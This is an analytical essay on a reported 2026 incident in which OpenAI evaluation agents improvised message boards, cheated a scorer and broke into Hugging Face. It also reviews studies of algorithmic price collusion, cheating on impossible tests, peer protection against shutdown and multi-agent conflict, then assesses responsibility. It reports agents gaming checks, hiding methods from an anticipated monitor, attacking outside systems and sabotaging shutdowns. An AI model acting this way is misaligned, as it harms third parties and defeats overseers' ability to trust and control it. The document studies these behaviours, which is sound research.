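The overall rate of improvised messages stayed flat. It should have risen if training had rewarded these messages as such, which is the simplest version of the account. The pattern makes more sense if training rewarded only the exchanges that helped an agent to pass, or if the model became better at using channels it was already trying.

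Huckins (2026), in *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (MIT Technology Review), sums up OpenAI's report by saying that the company had inadvertently trained the models to cheat and to communicate with each other. "Inadvertently" is accurate for the cheating but less so for the communication, which OpenAI trained deliberately. The only part it did not foresee was that the models would improvise their own channels.

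The AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish, whom Huckins quotes, wants developers to move beyond proxies for task completion. He thinks these proxies will make models very capable but not aligned, meaning that they will not reliably do what people intend. If he is right, fixing faulty tasks one by one will not solve the problem as long as the reward depends on passing a check.

### Persistence and reasoning effort

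OpenAI also trained the research model to be highly persistent. It found that its models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task and often turned to forbidden methods as they kept working. OpenAI had given the agents different limits on how much they could reason, some far above what its public products allow. Agents with higher reasoning effort were more likely to take part in the message board.

OpenAI set the limits itself, so an agent's existing inclination to cheat did not determine its budget. This makes the comparison closer to an experiment than the trends over training are. But it does not show that long reasoning made agents more willing to break the rules. If an agent had, say, a constant 1 per cent chance per hour of finding and joining the board, it would be more likely to join the longer it ran, even if its willingness stayed the same.

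chance of joining within 5 hours = 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5%

chance of joining within 50 hours = 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

The agent with 50 hours is about eight times as likely to join, although its motives are the same. A better measure would be the hourly rate of joining among agents still running. If that rate rose during a run, it would suggest that agents became more willing to break the rules as ordinary methods failed. A steady rate would mean that longer runs mainly gave them more opportunities to join.

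### Tasks that no model had solved

OpenAI reports that across many attempts in its internal evaluations, no model had produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22 per cent). But 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group.

| | Tasks no model had solved | All other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the benchmark | 198 | 700 |
| Share of the tasks discussed | 93% | 7% |
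| Average share for each task | 0.47% | 0.01% |

The ratio between the two averages is:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as any other task. Rounding has little effect on this ratio, since a true share anywhere between 92.5 and 93.5 per cent would put it between 44 and 51. If OpenAI counted each task once, however often agents mentioned it, agents discussed at most about 15 of the 700 other tasks. If it counted every mention, a few busy teams could have inflated the figure, because METR found that agents with the same task sometimes worked together.

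The ratio does not separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of running time. An agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops, whereas one with an unsolved task may continue until its budget runs out. If, hypothetically, agents with solvable tasks typically finished in an hour and agents with unsolved ones ran for two days, the second group would have had 48 times as long to find the board, and time alone could account for the whole ratio. To rule this out, OpenAI would have to compare agents that had been running for the same length of time, some with unsolved tasks and others with tasks that models sometimes solve.

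METR found from the transcripts that agents responded to faulty, impossible tasks by exploring widely for ways to cheat the scorer. Because the tasks concerned existing software, these agents often thought of downloading other versions of it or looking online for instructions, which led them to the package store.

A task that no model has solved may still be possible. *ExploitGym* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, acknowledges that some failures may come from flaws that nobody could exploit. According to METR, the benchmark's developers estimate that about 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be broken into through the intended flaw. That would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, yet OpenAI found only 198 that no model had solved.

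If the estimate is right, models must have correctly answered at least 70 tasks that are impossible to solve by the intended route. That is possible because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, which a model could have obtained in some other way. The estimate may also be too high. Some of the 198 unsolved tasks may be possible but very hard, so the 22 per cent failure figure can't be read as the share of tasks that are faulty.

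According to METR, an agent that submitted a calculated flag for an impossible task would have passed, but OpenAI reports no correct answer to any of the 198 tasks. Perhaps no agent submitted such a flag for these tasks, or OpenAI left the July runs or answers obtained by cheating out of its count. METR did not look closely at what agents did when they finally had to submit.

### What production instructions changed

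OpenAI evaluates research models with short, general instructions but gives its products more detailed ones. The instructions for Codex, its coding agent, encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how readily a model attacks infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this tendency could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model had a production system prompt (the standing instructions given before a task) and a production harness (the program that connects a model to its tools).

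The result is hard to interpret in detail. OpenAI credits the ChatGPT harness with the drop in one part of its report and the Codex harness in another. It publishes only the relative change, so the remaining attack rate is unknown. If 20 per cent of runs included an attack under the short instructions, a hundredfold drop would leave 0.2 per cent, or 20 runs in 10,000. OpenAI also does not name the model it tested. By 25 July it had stopped all use of the research model that drove the attack, so the experiments may not have included that model.

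Changing the prompt and the harness together also makes the results hard to interpret. The prompt may change what a model tries to do, while the harness may only make some actions harder, so a model could be just as willing to attack but have fewer ways to do it. Testing each change separately would show which one mattered.

Even with these gaps, this is the most direct causal evidence in OpenAI's report, because the company changed the conditions and observed what happened. Such a large drop would be hard to explain if the models pursued the same destructive goal in every setting. They may have a habit that depends on certain cues, or they may put the score first unless the instructions set clear limits. They may also have behaved better because the production setting looked more like real use.

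The wording of the instructions could matter a great deal. An agent can treat the July warning, that other approaches would fail, as information about the scorer and respond by hiding its method. A direct instruction not to touch outside systems gives it no similar reason to hide. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt or respond to her request for comment about it. ExploitGym comes with standard prompts, which a company can use unchanged or adapt.

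The experiments also measured attacks on infrastructure but did not measure communication, so they do not show whether production instructions would have kept the agents off the message board.

### An incentive that nobody had set

Before the attack, most of the agents' joint work went into trying to get past a transcript check that METR believes OpenAI was not running. If METR is right, the agents were responding in part to an incentive that nobody had set.

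A check that does not exist cannot reward or penalise anyone, so an explanation based on incentives must also include what the agents believed and some disposition to care about passing. This makes it close to an explanation based on goals.

An agent that wanted to pass had good reason to delay submitting a flag it could already calculate. It could still submit the flag at the end of the run, so if it had plenty of budget, it risked little by looking for a safer method first, even if it was not sure that the check existed. Pursuit of the task score explains this kind of planning better than a habit triggered by the message board does.

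People nevertheless contributed much to the mistake, through the benchmark's paper and the warning in the agents' instructions. Training may also have contributed. OpenAI lists persuading a language-model grader as a known form of reward hacking. If the research model had met such graders in training, it had good reason to expect another.

Adding the missing check to the scorer would probably have changed little in July, because the agents already behaved as though it existed. Telling them that only the flag counted might have removed their main reason for attacking Hugging Face, if they had believed it. But they would then have had a strong reason to submit calculated flags, and OpenAI would have learned nothing about their ability to exploit the intended flaws.

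### What outsiders could check

METR's investigation did not cover training, and the only transcript METR saw from before the package store's rebuild on 6 July came from an evaluation. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May. This agrees with OpenAI's account, but METR could not check the researchers' recollections against the training records.

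OpenAI asked METR to also examine whether the benchmark had contributed to the misconduct. METR concluded that impossible tasks had driven agents to look for ways to cheat, which supports one part of OpenAI's explanation. This conclusion is more independent than the evidence about training because METR based it on the July transcripts.

Some outside evidence predates the reports. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that METR could not confidently assess GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities because the model tried to cheat so often. This supports OpenAI's claim that cheating was a wider problem in its models, not limited to ExploitGym. It does not show how the tendency arose, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only a small share of the attackers.

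OpenAI has little to gain from admitting that it rewarded cheating in training, which makes the admission more credible. It has more to gain from calling the attack a rare outlier and from reporting that its production instructions would have made such behaviour much less likely. OpenAI's agents also improvised a message board on the German wiki during unrelated tasks, which is a reason to doubt that the attack was an outlier, at least in how the agents communicated.

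OpenAI trained the two models in the July attack differently and gave them the same benchmark, but their shares of the attackers do not show which was more likely to take part. Determining that would also require knowing how many instances of each model OpenAI launched and how large their budgets were, and OpenAI withheld some of these details.

A stronger test would compare models that differ in only one part of their training. OpenAI does not report retraining separate models without the collaboration tool, without the faulty tasks, or without the period in May and June when agents used the earlier message board. Such models could take the July evaluation in a sealed environment with a message board already in place. If the model without collaboration training ignored the board while the others joined in, that would be good evidence that this training caused the behaviour.

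A version needing fewer resources would compare saved copies of the research model from different stages of its training. OpenAI has kept copies in restricted storage. If later copies joined the board much more often than earlier ones under identical conditions, that would strengthen the case that something in training caused the behaviour. The comparison still could not show which rewards were responsible, because the model's abilities would also have changed between stages.

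## Experiments and market studies where the incentives are known

In a simulated market or a staged test, researchers can choose the payoffs, decide what each agent sees and repeat the run many times. Outsiders can't change what OpenAI rewarded in training and rerun the July attack. The oldest experiments of this kind concern programs that set prices, and they show that agents can coordinate without exchanging messages.

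### How pricing programs learn to punish price cuts

Economists often study price competition with the Bertrand model, in which firms set prices at the same time and customers then choose between them. If only one round matters, each firm gains by undercutting the other until prices reach the competitive level. This is the Nash equilibrium, where neither firm can earn more by changing its own price alone. A single owner of both firms would charge the higher monopoly price.

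Repetition changes the calculation, because a rival can answer a price cut in the next round. Suppose each firm earns 10 per round while both keep a high price. A firm that undercuts earns 15 once and then 6 per round for ever, because its rival also charges the competitive price from then on. If a firm values profit one round later at a fraction δ of profit now, keeping the high price pays when:

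10 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 15 + 6δ ÷ (1 − δ)

δ ≥ (15 − 10) ÷ (15 − 6) ≈ 0.56

With these invented numbers, two firms patient enough can keep prices high without an agreement, just because each wants profit. The inequality shows that high prices can last, but not that a program with no knowledge of economics would arrive at them.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether it would, using a simple form of reinforcement learning called Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table with an estimated value for each price it could charge after each recent pattern of prices. It sometimes tries a price at random, and after every round it updates the estimate for the price it chose:

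new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α sets how fast the program learns. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, without communicating. After a price cut, they charged low prices for a limited time, then gradually returned to high ones.

The update rule explains how this can happen. A price cut earns a good profit at once but leads to low profits later. The δ term carries that later loss back into the estimate for cutting the price. When that estimate falls below the one for keeping the price high, the program stops cutting. Economists call the pattern of prices "punishment", but the programs can produce it without any concept of a rival.

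The result held when costs or demand differed between firms, when there were more firms and when conditions were uncertain. The programs had not learned from human text, so role-play can't explain their behaviour. Each program's objective counted only its own firm's profit, and this was enough to produce the result once each program could respond to what the other did.

### German petrol stations

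Simulated programs can take a very long time to learn, so it is uncertain whether the same thing happens in real markets. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for it among German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had adopted the software, or when, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing that were typical of it. Most of these changes happened around the time the software became common.

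A station might buy the software because its margins are already changing, so a later change in margins may not be an effect of the software. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from decisions made at its brand's headquarters, which depend less on conditions at any one station.

In the working-paper version, Assad reports that adopting the software raised margins by 9 per cent, but only at stations that had competitors. In places with two stations, margins did not change when one adopted the software and rose by 28 per cent when both did. This pattern fits coordination better than it fits improved demand prediction alone, which should also have raised margins at stations with no competitors.

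This study is the best evidence from a real market, but the researchers controlled less than Calvano and colleagues did. They inferred from prices who had adopted the software and could not inspect it, so they don't know what it was designed to maximise or whether it punished price cuts. A brand that introduced the software may have changed other things at the same time.

### Language models as price-setters

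Language models don't need long training in a particular market, so a firm could start using one immediately. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could write plans for its next round. Its instructions made long-run profit the top priority, without mentioning collusion or retaliation or revealing that the competitor was a computer.

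On the researchers' scale, the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. They ran 21 markets with each of two sets of instructions. When they pointed out in the instructions that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds. When they repeated the importance of profit instead, prices were higher, and total profits came close to the highest possible. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the profit version with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72, so the effect remained after two years of progress in the models.

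The team also changed an agent's written reasoning to see whether its actions changed, a test that METR could not run on the deactivated OpenAI model. They returned a market to an earlier round, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war and let it choose again. Prices rose by 0.039, about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup. A sentence about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. Each replacement also wiped a second file of notes, but the wipe alone can't explain why prices rose in one case and fell in the other. The written plans therefore had a small causal effect. Only 239 of more than 88,000 sentences explicitly mentioned price wars.

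The same preference for profit over competition appeared in auctions. Two bidding agents kept their bids well below the item's value when their instructions stressed that lower bids mean lower payments, and each made an average profit of 11.5 per cent of that value. Profits fell to 0.6 per cent when the instructions stressed that higher bids win more often. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) later found that language-model agents divided the market between them when choosing how much of several goods to produce.

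### What makes the coordination break down

Later experiments show how much these results depend on the market. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 different time horizons and different access to data, and measured how far prices rose above the competitive level.

| Sellers in the market | Price above competitive level |
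|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

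The experiment with unequal data is close to a test of closing a channel between agents, which no published account of the 2026 incidents includes. The agents could not talk, so past prices were their only information about each other, and limiting one agent's access to them removed about two-thirds of the price increase. The rise with three sellers is more difficult to explain, since theory predicts that each extra seller makes high prices harder to maintain. Keppo and colleagues found that the three agents took much longer to settle.

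The short-sighted agents fit the inequality above, because a firm that ignores the future has no reason to fear retaliation. But an instruction meant to change a model's incentives does not always do so. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents that earlier profit was always preferable to later profit, prices averaged 1.685, almost exactly as before. The wording may have been too mild, or mentioning the future may have made the agents think about it more, as the researchers speculate.

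*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a harsher market, in which both firms sell the same product and the cheaper one takes every customer. Agents that saw raw price histories, including their rival's prices, and chose one price each round could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that saw summaries of their own profits and chose a spread of prices every 25 rounds moved towards competitive prices. When the researchers paired the two types, one agent sometimes set a high price as an anchor and the other repeatedly undercut it, which could keep both prices above cost.

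All these agents pursued profit, but the outcome also depended on how people had connected them to the market. Bichler and colleagues changed several features of that connection at once, however, so it is hard to say how much of the difference in outcomes came from seeing the rival's prices.

Agents may also coordinate prices through direct messages if they can send them. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) recounts a test by the company Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated vending business and could message rival agents. The model proposed common prices to them and later wrote to itself that "my pricing coordination worked". This resembles a human cartel more closely than the experiments without messages do, but it is one reported episode and does not show how often agents behave this way.

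### Whether this is really collusion

Some economists use "algorithmic collusion" for any price above the competitive level that learning programs produce without anyone designing them to. Fish and colleagues use the term in this sense, and so does *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024). The argument for this usage is that customers pay the same high price however it arises.

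Some definitions of collusion require a mechanism that sustains high prices. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes a distinction between "genuine" collusion, where rewards and punishments keep prices high, and "spurious" collusion, where the programs simply haven't learned that undercutting would be profitable. It cites Abada and Lambin, who attribute apparently collusive results in Q-learning to imperfect exploration. The paper's own analysis shows how programs can settle on a high price and stay there once they stop experimenting. *Online Optimization Algorithms* also cites work in which Q-learning programs that explored enough did not collude.

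Some studies clearly show high prices without punishment. Bichler and colleagues tested a simple learning rule called UCB, which favours options it has not tried much. Two UCB programs kept prices at 0.93 on a scale from cost (0) to the maximum (1), though each learned only from its own profits and never used its rival's price. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies firms that fit an incorrect model of demand and then choose the best price under that model. Even when the firms experiment independently, their prices become correlated and can rise above the competitive level.

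The evidence for punishment by language models falls between these cases and the Q-learning result. Fish and colleagues found that an agent's price tended to follow its competitor's previous price, and that this link was stronger under the instructions that produced higher prices (a coefficient of 0.103, against 0.022). This is consistent with agents rewarding and punishing each other, but an agent that copies market prices would show a similar link. The experiment with altered plans is better evidence that fear of a price war has some effect on the agents' prices.

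Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" for legal reasons. For assessing agency, it is more useful to ask whether one program's price depends on a prediction of the other's response. Two programs that both fail to explore other prices can get stuck at the same high price without adjusting to each other, just as two copies of a model can independently try the same forbidden shortcut.

### Tests that no honest solution can pass

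In the pricing studies, researchers set the payoff but did not forbid agents to charge high prices. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested models on tasks where passing conflicted with following instructions. The researchers changed the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification. For example, a test might require 3 when the correct answer was 2. The standard instructions told models to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so a model could pass only by cheating. This measures cheating more cleanly than ExploitGym, where nobody knows exactly which tasks are impossible.

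GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of tasks drawn from real software projects when one test was wrong, and on 54 per cent when tests contradicted one another. It cheated on only 2.9 per cent of short programming puzzles with one wrong test.

The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often models cheated on puzzles with contradictory tests. GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time under the loosest prompt, which was to follow the specification and pass all tests, but only 1 per cent of the time under the strictest, which included an instruction to stop and explain if a test was faulty. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from over 85 per cent to 33 per cent. The effect was much smaller on tasks from real software projects, where GPT-5 cheated 66 per cent of the time under a looser prompt and 54 per cent under the strict one.

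GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85 per cent of the time under one version of the instructions that did not ask them to pass the tests, so they seem to have treated passing as the aim without being told. Some of the cheating under the loosest instructions could still be a clumsy attempt to obey, since a model told to pass impossible tests can't follow all its instructions.

Zhong and colleagues also let models that found a fault request human intervention, which ended the task at once. On the software projects with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate dropped from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The agents in the July attack also faced impossible tasks, and almost none considered telling a person. If OpenAI's later models resemble GPT-5 in this respect, a clear way to report a broken task might have stopped some of the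 agents before they found the message board.

It is less clear why the exit works. A model may cheat because it sees no acceptable way to stop, and the exit provides one. Or it may infer from the new instruction that the grader now rewards reporting the fault, and report it for that reason. Højmark and colleagues' method of changing what a model believes about its grader could help distinguish these explanations.

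How the models cheated is also evidence about whether cheating is a fixed habit. OpenAI's models used four methods, including rewriting tests and recognising a particular test in order to return the expected answer. Claude models and the open model Qwen3-Coder rewrote the tests in more than 79 per cent of their successful cheats. Making the tests read-only therefore worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, but left other methods available. OpenAI's models seem to have pursued a pass flexibly, and the others to have followed a narrower routine. However, the variety appeared across many separate runs, so it does not show that one agent switched methods when its first was blocked.

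ImpossibleBench tests models after training, so it can't show whether rewarding a model for cheating makes it more likely to misbehave in other ways. OpenAI's explanation of the July attack depends on this effect, with rewards for shortcuts in training leading to break-ins at other companies.

### Protecting another model from shutdown

Some experiments test whether models help each other when the assigned task gives them no reason to. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 paper by Potter and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, a model worked on a task that could lead to another model's shutdown. The researchers told the model about its past dealings with the other model but never asked it to protect the other model. All eight models tested sometimes did so, by methods that included giving false answers, interfering with the shutdown and trying to copy the other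 model elsewhere.

The rate reached 99 per cent in some conditions, but that is a maximum, not an average. Rambler's *ИИ-модели без команды начали защищать друг друга от отключения* reports that Gemini 3 Flash interfered with the shutdown in about 15 per cent of cases when the other model was not a partner, and almost always when it was an ally. The difference suggests that the relationship described to the model mattered, because a general tendency to tamper with shutdown controls would produce similar rates in both conditions.

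Protecting the other model went against the assigned task, so pursuit of the task score is a poor explanation. Fortune (2026) quotes Dawn Song, who led the research, saying that the prompt did not mention protection. But the documents the model read did describe a relationship and a threat, which are common in stories. Duke University (2026) summarises two explanations that don't require friendship between models. The models may have absorbed patterns of loyalty and survival from human writing, or their safety training against causing harm may have extended to deleting another AI. The second would fit Claude's behaviour, since Rambler reports that Claude models often objected openly that shutting down the other model was unethical.

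A further study, by researchers in Stuttgart and Oxford, is known only through press reports. AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026), citing the German newspaper Bild, reports that agents assigned to supervise a partner tried to prevent its shutdown in 38.3 per cent of cases. Without a figure for agents that were not partners, it is hard to know how much of this behaviour was protection of a peer.

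*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested five models in seven settings for signs of "welfare regard", meaning concern for another entity for its own sake, and varied how much helping interfered with a model's other work. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the strongest signs. It helped more when helping interfered less, when the other model expressed more distress and when that model was larger. Both Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured models from their own family.

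Helping depended on how much the helper stood to lose. This resembles Cotra's description of the July agents, which she thought would accept a loss only if others stood to gain a lot. It is also evidence against a simple habit of helping, which should not depend much on the size of the loss. Cassel and colleagues say that they measured behaviour that looks like concern but could have another cause. They also say it is unclear whether such concern drove the cooperation at Hugging Face.

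### Copies with shared and conflicting tasks

If copies of a model cooperate because they barely distinguish themselves from one another, they should cooperate even when their tasks conflict. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes relevant experiments with groups of Claude agents. In one, which 新智元's *三个Claude互相封号、投毒、栽赃！* (2026) outlines, three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. Only one version could run in the end, and none of the agents knew about the others at first.

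The agents assumed that someone was sabotaging their work. They protected their own versions, stopped the others' programs and in some runs locked one another out. Each pursued its own task, at least until it understood the situation, so having the same parameters and safety training did not make them loyal to one another.

Many of the conflicts ended peacefully. Of 120 runs with Mythos 5, 98 per cent finished in a truce. The agents removed their hostile programs, apologised in writing and asked people to step in. In July, by contrast, no agent is known to have contacted a human. But the models came from different companies, and the Claude agents had a dispute that only a person could settle, while the agents in July were working together on an illicit project that a person would probably have stopped.

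Shared tasks produced more useful cooperation. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave 45 agents a common forum and asked them to look for flaws in 15 open-source projects. The group using Mythos Preview found 266 flaws with about 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 with 6.5 million. But the group was free to search more widely, and about half the flaws it found were outside the areas assigned to the separate agents. Within those areas, both used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so communication seems to have changed where the agents looked more than how efficiently they worked.

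冷眸 also reports that copies of a model tended to make the same choices, which caused congestion when they competed, and that agents in a market could settle on high prices through public signals without talking to one another. The pricing result agrees with Fish and colleagues' work, and the congestion shows similar behaviour without coordination.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) had agents act for different simulated users who shared something, such as a budget or a food order. In all four settings, the group of agents did worse than a single agent serving all the users. Some teams stalled as they grew, and some agents overrode other users' requests. A designated leader and clear priorities helped when the agents shared a budget. The July agents also relied on coordinators, but they had chosen these roles themselves.

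A group of agents may also behave less ethically than its members would alone. UA.News' *Anthropic study points to ethical risks of AI agent teams* describes 12 simulated business tasks in which teams of agents met their goals better than single agents but made less ethical decisions on average. When an agent refused on ethical grounds, the others could stop writing to it and continue with those that complied, so the refusal had no effect on the outcome. The same could happen on a message board if an agent that declines to join an attack drops out of the discussion. This can happen without the group deciding to misbehave.

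### Which explanations each design can separate

The four hypotheses were a habit triggered by context, pursuit of the task score, a disposition to help peers, and human direction or role-play. None of the designs separates all four. In the pricing experiments, profit replaces the task score.

| Design | What it can separate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning programs in a simulated market | Pursuit of a payoff from helping and role-play | Whether a learned response to prices is a habit or a goal |
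| Language models setting prices | Pursuit of profit from helping, since agents don't know that the rival is an AI | Whether they imitate business advice in their training text |
| Impossible coding tasks with varied instructions | Pursuit of a pass from obedience to the stated task | Whether a change of wording alters a cue or a belief about the grader |
| Shutdown of another model | Protection of a peer from pursuit of the assigned task | Role-play and an overextended rule against harm |
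| Help at different costs | A weighed preference for helping from a fixed habit | Whether the model cares about the other or acts out caring |
| Copies with conflicting tasks | Pursuit of one's own task from loyalty to copies | What the agents would do if they knew about one another from the start |

The table also shows why the results on helping are consistent. Models protected a peer when a scenario described a past relationship, and fought copies of themselves when an unknown rival kept undoing their work. Models may have a disposition to help that depends on how they understand their situation.

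### How far the results transfer

Rates measured in staged tests are a poor guide to rates elsewhere. GPT-5 cheated on 2.9 per cent of one set of altered coding tasks and 76 per cent of another, though the same researchers had altered both in the same way. A figure such as 38.3 or 99 per cent is therefore weak evidence of how often agents would protect one another in ordinary use.

The direction of an effect is more likely to carry over. German margins rose only where both stations seem to have adopted pricing software, as one would expect from the simulations. Even the direction may not carry over, since *Online Optimization Algorithms* cites research in which collusion broke down when programs applied what they had learned in training to a different market. An effect found with several models and wordings, such as the high prices set by language models, deserves more confidence than one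 found in a single scenario.

The payoffs in the markets also differ from those in the July attack. A seller can gain at the others' expense by undercutting them, but in July, as far as the published accounts show, one agent's pass took nothing from another's. The agents therefore had much less incentive to defect, and a larger group brought more information and more volunteers. Keppo and colleagues found almost no price increase with five sellers, but this is weak evidence that a group of 1,200 agents could not keep cooperating. Anthropic's 45 agents with a shared forum are a closer model of the attack than any of the markets, though Anthropic had given them the forum and a common task.

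Models may also treat a staged scenario as fiction. One agent in AISI's tests seems to have thought that real developers were part of its exercise, and a model that reads about a threatened partner may conclude that the partner is invented. Rambler reports that models also protected peers when using real software tools for agents. Those tools make the setting more realistic, but the threat can still be invented.

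In nearly all these experiments, the researchers put the agents in contact through visible prices, a forum or a description of a past partner. The OpenAI agents had to discover one another and build their own channel. The experiments are therefore better evidence of why agents cooperate once they are in contact than of why agents meant to be isolated went looking for help.

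## Causal and moral responsibility

The attack harmed people who had no part in OpenAI's tests. Hugging Face had to shut out intruders and replace credentials, and agents copied some private data from its platform into public repositories. "Responsibility" for this harm can mean having caused it, deserving blame for it, or having to answer for it and put it right. Someone can be responsible in one of these senses but not another. A driver whose brakes fail without warning causes a crash but is not to blame, and a company may owe its customers repairs for a defect that no employee could have noticed. Knowing whether the agents had goals would therefore not be enough to determine who is responsible in each sense.

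### Degrees of causal responsibility

Under a simple test of causation, an act causes an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test gives an odd result when more people take part than are needed. If eleven people vote unanimously for a motion that needs six votes, no single vote makes a difference, so nobody seems to have caused the motion to pass.

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern addressed this problem in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). For each act that counts as a cause, they ask how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on that act. If the smallest such number is k:

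degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

In the unanimous vote, five other people would have to switch sides before one vote decided the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the vote had been six to five, each voter in the majority would have a degree of 1. An act that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Suppose that any m of them would have been enough. One agent's participation then decides the outcome only if exactly m − 1 others take part, so 700 − m of the others would have to drop out first:

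k = 700 − m

degree of each agent = 1 ÷ (701 − m)

| Agents needed (m) | Others that would have to drop out (k) | Degree of each agent | Sum over all 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 699 | 1/700 | 1 |
| 350 | 350 | 1/351 | about 2 |
| 690 | 10 | 1/11 | about 64 |
| 700 | 0 | 1 | 700 |

Each agent's degree of responsibility is lowest when one agent could have carried out the whole attack alone, because the other 699 make any one agent redundant. The degrees are not shares of a fixed total, as the last column shows. When the attack requires every agent, each is fully responsible in this sense.

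Nobody knows the value of m, and it depends on which outcome is being explained. OpenAI attributes the main chain of intrusions to one instance of the research model, and other instances repeated parts of it. If the outcome is any break-in at all, m may therefore be close to 1, although that instance also used what others had shared. Reaching 41 servers and four private repositories probably took more agents.

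The formula also assumes that the agents were interchangeable. Agent 38148c found the Hugging Face logins and later the first way to extract the company's internal data. If no other agent would have found these, 38148c scores 1 whatever m is.

The formula also assumes that each agent's choice could have been different while the others stayed the same. But most of the attackers were copies of one model. If different training would have kept all of them from joining, the model's disposition to join scores 1 when treated as a single cause, while each agent still scores 1/(701 − m). The result therefore depends on how the analyst divides the event into causes. The formula counts every change equally, whether it is stopping one agent or rewriting a company's security policy.

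### Design decisions and missed warnings as causes

A decision without which the attack could not have happened has a k of 0 and scores 1. The clearest example is OpenAI's decision to resume its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in those tests. The shared package store probably scores 1 too, unless the agents would have found another way to meet and reach the internet.

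The shared login for the store is a more doubtful root cause. Agents used it to build the message board in May, but OpenAI had removed it from new research runs by 6 July, and agents still built a new board two days later. According to METR, they needed only the minimal permissions for installing software. The login may have contributed to the July attack mainly through training, if the model learned in May and June to look for such boards.

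Many causes can score 1 at once, but if any one of the 14 exposed logins would have been enough, each exposure scores 1/14. The unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software score 1 if the agents had no other way in. Yet Hugging Face was the victim, and a company cannot repair a flaw it has no reason to suspect. A high degree of causation therefore does not establish fault, because the formula does not account for what people knew, intended or had a duty to do.

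Causal responsibility for the missed warnings works differently from that of the 700 agents. Suppose that acting on any one of the warnings in May, June or early July would have prevented the attack. The attack could then happen only if every warning was missed, so each failure scores 1. Giving more people the chance to stop a disaster does not reduce each person's causal responsibility for failing to do so.

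Acting on one warning might not have been enough. OpenAI responded to the compromise of its package store in early July, but the agents soon found another way out. To prevent the attack, OpenAI would probably have had to keep the tests closed until someone understood how the agents were communicating, or isolate the agents much more strictly.

### What OpenAI could have foreseen

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should expect to have for an outcome, given what they believe before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. All ten have a degree of blame of 1/10, because each had a one in ten chance of firing the live bullet, as far as he knew.

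A person may be at fault for what they believe. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing about its dangerous side effects. The doctor is blameless given what they knew, but they should have read the medical literature, which described the side effects.

The same distinction applies to the restart on 7 July. Suppose the managers thought there was a 2 per cent chance that it would lead to an attack on an outside company, but would have put the chance at 20 per cent if they had known about the message board:

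blame given what they believed = 0.02 × 1 = 0.02

blame given what they should have known = 0.20 × 1 = 0.20

The probabilities are invented to show that the argument over blame depends mostly on whether the managers should have known about the board.

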